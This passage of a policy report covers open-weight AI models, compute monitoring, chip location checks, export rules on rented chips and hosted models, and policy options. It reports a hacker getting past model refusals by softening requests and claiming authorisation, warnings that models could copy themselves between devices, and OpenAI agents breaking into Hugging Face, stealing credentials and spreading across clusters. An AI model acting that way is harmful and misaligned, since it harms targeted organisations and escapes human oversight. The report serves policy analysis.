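A customer who wanted to disguise a workload could add pointless calculations or change the timing of the work so that it resembled something else. This would waste computing power, and nobody has measured how much a successful disguise would take. Ansari's April paper adds that workloads are identified less accurately when a developer spreads training across providers.

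Even a perfect training classifier would not detect misuse of a finished model. Goemans and colleagues considered whether providers could look for unusual amounts of inference, since searching a large body of code for flaws takes many attempts, but they doubt that providers could tell this apart from ordinary heavy use. They see more promise in combining signals. If a filter detected a dangerous request and the customer's compute use rose sharply at the same time, the provider might be justified in opening a few specific logs, unless it had already verified that the customer was, for example, a security company.

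That arrangement could work for an inference host, which already handles the text. A company renting out bare machines would need new privacy technology to run the filter, and Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on that scale would be legal or affordable. They also cite a think tank's argument that KYC for cloud companies conflicts with privacy rules. This kind of monitoring would worsen any conflict, because it covers what customers write as well as who they are.

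### Where a chip is

Location checks rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a landmark server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer in less than 17 milliseconds. A chip's owner can add a delay to make it seem further away but can't make it seem closer. Real networks are slower than light and rarely take a direct route, so a chip will often seem further away than it is even if its owner adds no delay.

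Ansari's April paper cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The H100 already has secure hardware that could sign the replies. But the method can't distinguish between neighbouring cities, and it fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key and uses it on another machine near the landmark. The method may be good enough to show that a shipment has moved to another continent, which is what export officials mainly want to know.

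The check has a more basic limit for overseeing rented chips, because it locates the hardware and not the person using it. A chip can be where its owner says it is while a customer on the other side of the world uses it over the internet.

The main US proposal to require such checks is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. It would require location verification on export-controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law, but Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025. In April 2026 Ansari found that export controls still provided no way to verify where chips went after they were sold, and there is no clear sign that this has changed.

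Political pressure for automatic location checks on chips grew in December 2026. Members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive at hearings in both houses about allegations that its chips had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. According to Hashim and colleagues, he had told a reporter earlier in the year that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips it shipped to Megaspeed, and Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged him on this. An automatic location check would make such a claim easier to test than a count by the seller.

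### What a chip is running

Attestation lets hardware produce signed evidence about the software it is running. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 during manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries a valid signature, and it can then produce a signed report for another computer to verify. In principle, a developer could use this to prove that it had run a particular safety test, or that a training run had stayed below a threshold, without revealing the model.

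Proofs about a large model are harder. In the research that Ansari's April paper reviews, secure computing on GPUs did not yet work across several chips at once, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of GPUs would support this. That limit would rule out proofs about GLM-5.3 or any frontier training run.

Attackers have also had years to study similar protections on ordinary processors. Researchers repeatedly broke Intel's SGX, for example, by measuring side effects of a calculation or disturbing the chip while it ran. Someone who owns the machine can take their time doing this. Ansari therefore argues that the hardware should let an inspector see when someone has tampered with it, since nobody can make tampering impossible.

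Attestation is better at confirming that a customer is running an approved model than at catching a forbidden one. A file is usually identified by its digital fingerprint, which changes if even one weight is changed. A provider could accept only approved models, but then every customer with a legitimate fine-tuned model would need to get it approved.

The same secure hardware can also work against oversight, because it lets customers hide their work completely from the provider. Egan and Heim note that some clouds sell it for this purpose. It can help regulators only if providers require customers to prove something in return for that privacy.

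Each chip could also count its own calculations, so that regulators wouldn't have to rely on billing records. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari's April paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a secure version and another four years for it to spread. If chip makers had started at the end of 2026, secure counters would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

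### Machines that no provider controls

All of the customer checks need a company that can carry them out. Someone who buys a server and puts it in an office has no provider, and neither do the owners of unsecured servers whom no one can identify. A token network can have many machine owners but no company responsible for checking customers. Ratio1's identity checks show that a network can verify its suppliers, so it could presumably verify customers too if the people running it were willing.

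Location checks and attestation are part of the chip, so in theory they could work without a provider, but they depend on features found mainly in recent data-centre chips. Someone who runs a model at home on an older gaming card could keep doing so offline for years, whatever Congress required of new chips.

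## Export controls on rented chips and hosted models

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could legally rent it in Malaysia or Singapore and use it over the internet. A new rule now limits this for large customers. Lawyers disagree about whether using an AI model on someone else's server counts as an export, so export law is a less certain way to control models than chips.

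### How renting became a way round the controls

BIS concluded in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not apply to companies that provide computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips in a rented server stay where they are, and the customer receives only the results of the computing. A Malaysian data centre could therefore import chips under the rules for Malaysia and rent all of them to a company in Shenzhen that could not have bought them.

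This mattered little until the US began to restrict the chips themselves. By February 2026, cloud access had become "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around the controls, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

Congress tried to close the gap first. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate how foreigners use export-controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*. In November the administration acted by regulation instead.

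### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. The rule is "interim final", meaning it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still change the rule in response.

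Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the fullest account of the rule. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. The rule doesn't declare that renting out computing power is an export.

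Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The data centre can be anywhere. A Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary is covered, but a Japanese company with Chinese staff isn't. Chip sellers and data centres must check whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer, which makes it harder to hide ownership behind a shell company.

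The rule also applies if the customers change later. Suppose a data centre in Japan buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, loses the contract and wants to rent the chips to a Chinese developer. It would need a licence for the new use. If another company had bought the chips in the meantime, that company would need one too, even if it had no part in the original sale. A company also can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server. Foreign products with a small share of American parts are often exempt from US export controls, but that exemption doesn't apply here.

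Recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt. A data centre may have trouble confirming that a customer uses its chips only for recommendations, since the same chips can train a language model.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the rule describes these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Shipments to companies with US headquarters are exempt if monthly reports are filed. Amazon can therefore keep adding chips to a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a local neocloud has to apply for one to install the same chips.

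Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Many of them probably signed their contracts when BIS's position was that renting out computing power was not an export. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's position on the legality of these older arrangements contestable. The threat should work well on a neocloud that plans to buy more American chips, but less well on one that doesn't.

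### How many chips the threshold allows

"Significant" computing power means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export controls. For a single chip:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for about 15,800 TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 758 H100s

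The table compares this limit with some of the uses of rented chips in earlier examples.

| What the customer does | H100s | TPP | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs one copy of GLM-5.3 at 4 bits | 8 | 127,000 | 1% |
| Runs one copy of GLM-5.3 at 8 bits | 16 | 253,000 | 2% |
| Serves GLM-5.3 to a thousand people at once | 320 | 5.1 million | 42% |
| Rents as much as possible without triggering the rule | 758 | 12 million | 100% |
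| Trains a model with 10²⁵ calculations in 90 days | 3,200 | 50.6 million | 422% |

One eight-chip server can hold a compressed version of one of the best open-weight models, and it uses about 1% of the limit. TPP doesn't measure memory. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same speed, so a server with eight H200s can hold GLM-5.3 at 8 bits and also uses only 1%. Faster chips use up the limit sooner. A B200 counts for roughly 36,000 TPP, so about 330 of them reach the limit.

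The threshold is more relevant to training, and the rule's stated aim is to make it harder for companies from these countries to "train advanced SI models" (SI stands for "super intelligence"). But the threshold limits how much computing power a customer has at any one time, however long the customer keeps it. At the training speed assumed earlier, 758 H100s would take a little over seven months to match Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Kimi K2.5, one of the strongest open-weight models of January 2026, and almost seven years to match its estimate for GPT-5. A patient developer could therefore stay under the limit and train a model that would have been close to the open-weight frontier a year ago, although it would have few chips left for experiments.

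In January 2025 the US government had set a much higher figure for small shipments of chips. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* describes an exception for amounts too low to present significant national security risks, up to 26,900,000 TPP, or about 1,700 H100s. The exception was for buyers in less sensitive countries, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the lower figure for Chinese customers.

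### One customer or many, one site or several

The law firms describe the threshold slightly differently. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power for "companies" in the listed countries and suggests that operators consider separating these customers from others. Wiley refers to computing power for "an entity". The difference could matter to a data centre with a hundred Chinese customers that each rent one eight-chip server. Together they use 800 H100s, which exceeds the limit, but each uses only 1% of the limit.

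A developer might also spread its work over several sites. The rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. A neocloud that serves a Chinese customer with 500 H100s in each of two such buildings must therefore count them as 1,000.

The rule is less clear when the customer connects the sites. If a developer used DiLoCo to split the 10²⁵-calculation run in the table among ten unrelated providers, each would supply 320 chips, less than half the limit. Regulators could argue that the developer's software links the sites, because the definition includes digital links. But no provider would have an obvious way to find out about the other nine.

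### Who remains outside the rule

The rule can apply to large customers with a known connection to a listed country. These include the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models, so the rule may slow the release of stronger ones over time. It does not affect models that are already public.

The control also doesn't affect small users. Someone in Ohio who rents a server to write ransomware is far below the threshold and has no connection to a listed country. A renter in Russia would have that connection but would still be far below the threshold, though sanctions might stop the rental. Even a few hundred chips, which could run a thousand AI agents, would be below the threshold.

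Data centres in the US also seem to be outside the rule, because chips that stay in the country are not exported. The Remote Access Security Act was partly a response to this problem. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the bill aims to bring some foreign use of computers in the US under export law. For now, a Chinese developer might be able to rent a large cluster in Texas from a willing provider.

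### The first weeks

Chip sellers quickly went further than the rule requires. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, cites two people who said sellers had told neoclouds they wouldn't supply chips if any capacity went to Chinese companies. A seller can't easily tell whether a neocloud's Chinese business will stay below 758 H100s for years, so a complete ban is simpler and legally safer. It could also affect small Chinese start-ups that the rule doesn't restrict.

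Nvidia had already begun to limit this business. A week before the rule, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia wanted its partners to rent at least 51% of their capacity to customers from outside China. Since the rule took effect, Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, presumably the four that now need licences.

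*US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) describes resale offers for thousands of B300s, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Jack Duhamel, the president of the marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the surge in offers directly to the rule and said that one seller had given it as the reason for selling. Two other people said the chips had been intended for data centres that rent to Chinese companies.

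Asian data centres are also offering spare capacity to American customers. The rent for a B300 fell by about 7% in the month to 26 November, but the rule had been public for only ten days by then, so it may not explain all of the fall. H100 rents were rising in late November, which suggests that the surplus was mainly in the newest chips. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected results to stay strong because demand far exceeded supply.

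The rule therefore seems to be moving chips to other customers, not taking them out of use. That still serves its purpose of limiting what Chinese companies can train. But it could slightly raise the risk of open-weight models being misused, because a data centre that has lost a large customer needs new ones and may accept many small ones it knows little about.

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Singapore's ministries said they were consulting the companies affected and did not condone using ties to Singapore to get round other countries' export controls, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reported.

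### Smuggling and enforcement

Chips still reach China illegally. A reporter found B300 servers for sale in Shenzhen in November, and one vendor there said Russians and Iranians also bought Nvidia chips from him. Prices were as high as $3.4 million per server, five to six times the US price, according to Ferreira (2026) in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

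Prices have risen steeply. Earlier in the year, The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* reported a price of about $1 million, and by 9 November Downing reported $2.8 million. These are mostly asking prices, and the reports may describe different equipment. But at the late-November rent of $9.52 an hour for a B200, $3.4 million would rent a server with eight of them for about five years, which helps explain why Chinese companies preferred to rent.

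The open sale of banned servers is evidence of weak enforcement, but the high prices suggest the controls have made these servers scarce. A Chinese company paying six times the US price gets a sixth as many chips for its money. The Standard's sources attributed the sharp rise in prices to pressure on the grey market and strong demand from Chinese technology companies.

Larger diversions may not go through market stalls. Epoch AI describes the indictment of several Supermicro employees, whom US prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China through an intermediary. It also cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Neither the indictment nor the reporting proves guilt, but both cases involve quantities far above the new threshold.

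A company that would smuggle chips is unlikely to report honestly on who rents them. BIS relies heavily on sellers and data centres to vet their customers, but they lose business if they find a problem. Sellers can't protect themselves by not asking, because export law treats awareness that a violation is highly probable as knowledge of it, but it is difficult to prove what a seller in another country was aware of. Chip location checks could reveal smuggling, but not remote use.

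The US can pressure governments as well as companies. According to Stan, the rule includes a warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licensing requirements. That threat may matter more to Malaysia or Singapore than a penalty on a single neocloud.

The January 2026 policy on H200s makes the rule harder to justify, because it lets BIS approve some sales to China itself. The policy, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to US customers. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to buy H200s for a data centre at home, while a Malaysian neocloud would need a licence to obtain the same chips and rent many of them to that company. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that the H200 licences were difficult to audit and enforce. A provider abroad could at least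 cut off a customer renting the chips.

### Is access to a hosted model an export?

The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an export control directive. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export the models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. The government lifted the order less than three weeks later without settling the legal question.

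Users of the models received only text while the weights stayed on the server, so nobody sent the models abroad in the ordinary sense. BIS had said in several advisory opinions that this kind of access to software is not an export. According to Wiley, the opinions allowed a company to host software in the US for foreign users if the users could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. On that reasoning, neither chatting with Fable 5 nor using a rented chip was an export.

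US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. The government's case for applying this rule is much stronger for a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works with a model's code or weights than for a foreign customer who only sees its answers. An answer could also contain controlled technology, such as detailed instructions for making a restricted product. But that is an argument for controlling particular answers, and it would not naturally justify denying the whole model to a foreign student who wants help with an essay.

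The Remote Access Security Act is also at most weak evidence against the government's position, because the bill would be less necessary if BIS already had clear authority over remote use. The bill's supporters could reply that they only wanted to remove doubt.

The November rule doesn't settle the question. BIS was able to restrict rented chips without declaring remote use an export because someone has to ship the chips to the data centre first. A lab that serves a model from the US ships nothing abroad, so BIS has no shipment to which it could attach a similar condition. But if the lab copies its weights to a data centre in another country, the copy does cross a border.

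If a broad reading meant that foreigners needed a licence to use American closed models, many could also switch to GLM-5.3, where the labs could not monitor them. Such an order makes most sense when the closed model can do something dangerous that no public model can. Anthropic argued that this condition was not met in June.

### The repealed control on weights

For a time, US regulations treated some model weights as a controlled item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration published in its last week, created a category, 4E091, for the weights of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. It excluded open-weight models. A lab that wanted to copy a covered model to a foreign data centre would have needed a licence or an exception.

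The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including 4E091. The removal changed little in practice, since BIS says the government never enforced the framework. But the US no longer has a general export category designed for frontier model weights, though it is tightening controls on the chips that run them.

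The repeal doesn't rule out another directive like the one in June. The government issued that directive a year after saying it would not enforce the framework, so it evidently believed it had other legal authority for it. But a lab now has less warning of when it might need a licence, because there is no published threshold to compare its model with.

### Where export law can still affect open-weight models

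Open weights are harder to control than closed ones because US export law generally doesn't apply to published technology and software. Khawam accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at "the right chokepoints".

The argument fits the chip controls best. A developer needs thousands of advanced chips to train a new frontier model, and few companies can supply them. If the controls delay a Chinese developer by six months, everyone who would download its next model, including those who would misuse it, waits six months longer. The controls don't limit use after the model is released, because a user needs only one or two servers to run it. Better training methods can also partly make up for a shortage of chips, as Kimi K2.5 shows.

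A government could also act just before publication, while the developer still has the only copy of the model. The US Commerce Department might try to require American developers to get a licence before release. This would probably lead to a free speech dispute, as earlier restrictions on publishing encryption code did. The requirement also wouldn't cover the strongest open-weight models, which come from China.

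Conditions on chip exports might indirectly apply to some of these models. For example, the January 2026 policy on H200s restricts transfers of weights trained on those chips. That condition would not cover a Chinese developer that trained on chips rented abroad, smuggled chips or Chinese chips.

Export controls could also cover access to closed models, which developers can distil into open-weight models. Requiring a licence for customers with Chinese owners would legally oblige labs to keep distillers out, but labs already have strong commercial reasons to do so. Anthropic alleges that the distillers it has accused used fraudulent accounts, and such accounts could also hide Chinese ownership.

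### China's draft controls

China may have more direct power over open-weight releases than the US does, because most of the leading developers are Chinese. On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers developers who deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or an API. The US directive in June took the opposite position on hosted models.

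The draft also exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. Foreigners could still download GLM-5.3, and hosts could still run it, without Beijing's permission. The exemption protects the international popularity of Chinese models, which depends largely on free downloads.

The draft's promise of simplified licensing for open-source exports implies that a developer might need a licence before publishing a restricted model for the first time. The ministry says that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

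The effect depends on which models end up on the list and how the ministry treats applications. It could approve nearly every release within days, or it could use the licence to hold back a model with dangerous cyber abilities or to keep China's best work from American competitors. Z.AI chose to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and under the draft the ministry might be able to impose a longer delay on the next model.

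## Policy options when models can be run anywhere

Customer checks, training thresholds and export rules work best when a dangerous model needs a lot of hardware, because regulators can find and count hardware. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) used the term "Big Compute" for the assumptions that few companies can afford to build a capable model, that regulators can estimate a model's abilities from the computing that went into it, and that the data centres are too big to hide. Kembery warned that these conditions might not last, and expected small models, hidden models, improvements made after training, decentralised training and open weights to erode them.

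One estimate is that the methods for training language models double in efficiency every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. At the central rate, the computing needed for a given ability would fall about 140-fold over five years, but the interval allows anything from 25-fold to 2,600-fold. A government that sets a compute threshold now therefore has little idea how capable a model just below it will be in 2031.

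Governments and companies have four main options. They can keep the most dangerous weights closed, control large pools of computing power, give defenders early access to strong models, or keep access wide. They can combine these, though wide access conflicts with limits on release.

### Keeping the most dangerous weights closed

The case for limiting release is that a developer can correct a mistaken delay but not a mistaken release. If a model might help someone kill many people, it makes sense to ask for evidence of safety before release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of release, with developers opening a model further as they show that doing so is safe. Z.AI's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 was a very short version of this approach.

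For such limits to work, someone has to recognise a dangerous model before its release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told US agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release and to develop a classified process for measuring their cyber abilities, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The center also notes that hundreds of public tests measure what models can do, while developers mostly test safety in private and against their own standards. A download site that wanted to turn away dangerous models would therefore have little information for identifying them. A review before release also misses abilities that people add later through fine-tuning or better tools.

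Limits on publishing models have to cover every developer with a comparable model, because criminals can use any equivalent that another developer publishes. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. A US ban could bind American developers, hosts and download sites, which would make the models harder to find. But it couldn't stop Chinese developers from publishing models, which only Beijing's draft export controls might do.

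A model that resisted tampering would make the choice easier. Researchers are trying to build one and are also training models without harmful data, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A recent preprint found that no existing method withstands every attack. Leaving out harmful data is probably more useful against biological weapons than against hacking, because a model that programs well already has much of the knowledge a hacker needs.

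### Is it an unwinnable battle?

Some people think limits on access are futile. Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June on the national security site Lawfare. He expects everyone to eventually have a model as capable as Mythos on their desk, so he wants governments to put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing computer systems.

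His main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with partly automated attacks. OALABS, a security research group, obtained the hacker's working files. The hacker was careless enough to edit his CV on a hacked server, which revealed his full name, and he often gave the AI only vague instructions. He used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he got what he wanted by toning down the request and insisting that he had permission to test the target.

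The case is good evidence that a model can't tell an authorised test from a crime by reading the request, but weaker evidence that controls on weights are pointless. The hacker left a record with two companies, which could have closed his accounts and can use such cases to improve their filters. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local machine. That is plausible, but nobody has tested the model on the same targets.

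The same newsletter suggests a reply in its discussion of Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against the services that criminals use to spread malware. Many of these services come back. Police disrupted Bumblebee in May 2024, and it had returned by October. But after police took down Rhadamanthys, a program for stealing passwords and other data, in November 2025, its customers had to spend time rebuilding their attacks around something else. Some sellers became more suspicious and tightened their rules on who could buy. Uren doesn't consider the campaign a failure just because police have to keep repeating it.

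Limits on models could reduce harm in the same way without stopping every criminal. The comparison is imperfect because police can seize a server again if it reappears, whereas a downloaded model stays on its owner's disk. Friction therefore does most of its work before publication, as delay. Suppose that attacks using a new model become rarer as defenders fix their systems, with the rate halving every six months. If defenders make this progress whether or not the weights are public, then:

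total attacks with a delay of d months = total attacks without a delay × 2^(−d ÷ 6)

To illustrate with invented numbers, a six-month delay might prevent half of the attacks, and a two-week delay about 5%, if defenders use the time to prepare. If they do nothing until the attacks begin, even a long delay only postpones the harm.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a different argument against acting early. It argues that demanding restrictions before anything has gone wrong uses up political capital, so it is worthwhile only if waiting for the first warning would be too late. The essay says this is true of a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not of criminal hacking with open weights, because early attacks would alert everyone.

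That seems right for ordinary cybercrime, which starts small and leaves victims who can complain. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where the first successful attack could be catastrophic. Early attacks might persuade a government to restrict the next model, but the one criminals were already using would still be available.

### Controlling large pools of computing power

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies the idea of nuclear nonproliferation to AI. It proposes keeping the weights of dangerous models and large numbers of AI chips away from rogue actors. Once a model's weights are public, only chip controls remain. These can still prevent a great deal of harm if the worst uses of AI need many chips, if authorities can see who has them, and if attackers can't use lots of small machines instead.

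Some of the worst uses of language models need very little computing power. Instructions for making a dangerous weapon might run to 10,000 tokens. At the speed and price of Z.AI's own service, GLM-5.3 would write that much text in under two minutes for 4.4 cents. A thousand attempts would cost $44, and asking the model for help with laboratory mistakes would add little to that. Any limit on computing power strict enough to stop someone from doing this would also stop almost everyone else who uses a language model. Controls on materials and equipment, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, are much better suited to this danger.

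The strategy works better against large-scale attacks. If one copy of GLM-5.3 can serve 50 agents on 16 H100s, attacking 10,000 organisations at the same time with 10,000 agents would take 3,200 chips, which would cost about $9,400 an hour. Few providers could supply that many chips without noticing who the customer was. An attacker with only 320 chips could work through the same targets, but it would take ten times as long. In that time, the first victims could warn the others, and software makers could fix the flaws.

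It is uncertain how long attackers will need data centres. According to the MIT Technology Review digest, Anthropic has warned that models may soon copy themselves between devices without using a data centre, possibly through smart TVs and household appliances. The full GLM-5.3 is far too big to run on a television, but a much smaller model might fit, and Kembery's efficiency figures suggest that small models will keep getting more capable. Regulators could lower their thresholds in response, but then they would have to check many more ordinary customers.

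### Giving defenders a head start

If defenders get access to a flaw-finding model before attackers do, they can fix the flaws in their software first. This was the idea behind Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview from April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, says most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6.

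Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The table shows its progress on flaws rated high or critical.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, almost all by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
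| Fixed | 75 |

The 530 reports include 175 that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked to receive flaws directly.

Finding flaws had become easier than fixing them. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic also gives two less worrying reasons for the low number of fixes. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers had probably also fixed flaws without announcing it.

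A lead of a few months may not be enough to fix the flaws. If the unchecked flaws turn out to be serious at the same rate as the checked ones, the scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. At 75 fixes a month, repairing them would take more than four years. At ten times that rate, it would take about five months, slightly longer than the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. For a flaw that Anthropic reported on 22 May, the 90 days ran out on 20 August, about a week before the weights came out, and users then still had to install the fix.

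Companies that own their code can fix vulnerabilities faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning tool used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 of them, though Anthropic doesn't say how serious they were. A few months may therefore be enough time to protect a browser that updates itself, but probably not a volunteer-run library that thousands of other products have copied, or a hospital that rarely updates its software.

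*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, calls the project a "fantastic PR move". It denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic withheld the details. The complaint about fixes is fair, although the figures come from Anthropic. Withholding details protects users until fixes are widely installed, but it prevents outsiders from checking the partners' total of more than 10,000 flaws. CAISI's tests put Mythos Preview well ahead of other models at building exploits, a skill related to finding flaws but different from it.

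Someone also has to decide who gets a head start. Anthropic chose partners whose software many others rely on, which spreads the benefit widely. Smaller organisations had to wait for their suppliers to make fixes.

### Keeping access wide

Supporters of wide access object to leaving such choices to one company. According to the same digest, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power, and she would treat the technology as a public good. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models, which people would run on the chips his company sells.

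The blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns of a future in which AI or a small group of unelected people controls humanity, even if everyone is well off. It therefore opposes measures that reduce competition between AI companies or reserve advanced AI for a select few, but accepts narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. A rule against publishing models that had shown a dangerous ability in biology might well qualify. This position is closer to tiered release than it appears in public debate.

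Open weights spread some kinds of power better than others. They protect users from a developer that spies on them or cuts them off, and from a government order like the one that switched off Fable 5 in June. They do less to limit the power of an organisation with a million chips, which can run the same free model on a scale nobody else can match. Even with open weights, five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

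Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in a September 2026 essay that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and urged companies to slow the growth of its abilities, according to *Cyber attacks?* by Blanchette and Vaast. Anthropic had argued against open release in May, writing that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview. It warned that if someone released a comparable model without such safeguards, almost anyone could soon exploit flawed software far more cheaply.

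Caution at the major labs does little about weights that other developers publish. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* criticises Amodei for relying on guardrails trained into a model, which users of open models can remove. If only the major labs agreed to slow down, their lead could shrink, leaving defenders less time to prepare, unless open-weight developers also slowed because they had no stronger models to copy.

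### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-known example in favor of wide access is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agents used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software and run their own code on one machine. They took control of the machine, stole passwords and access keys, and spread to several clusters over a weekend. The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion.

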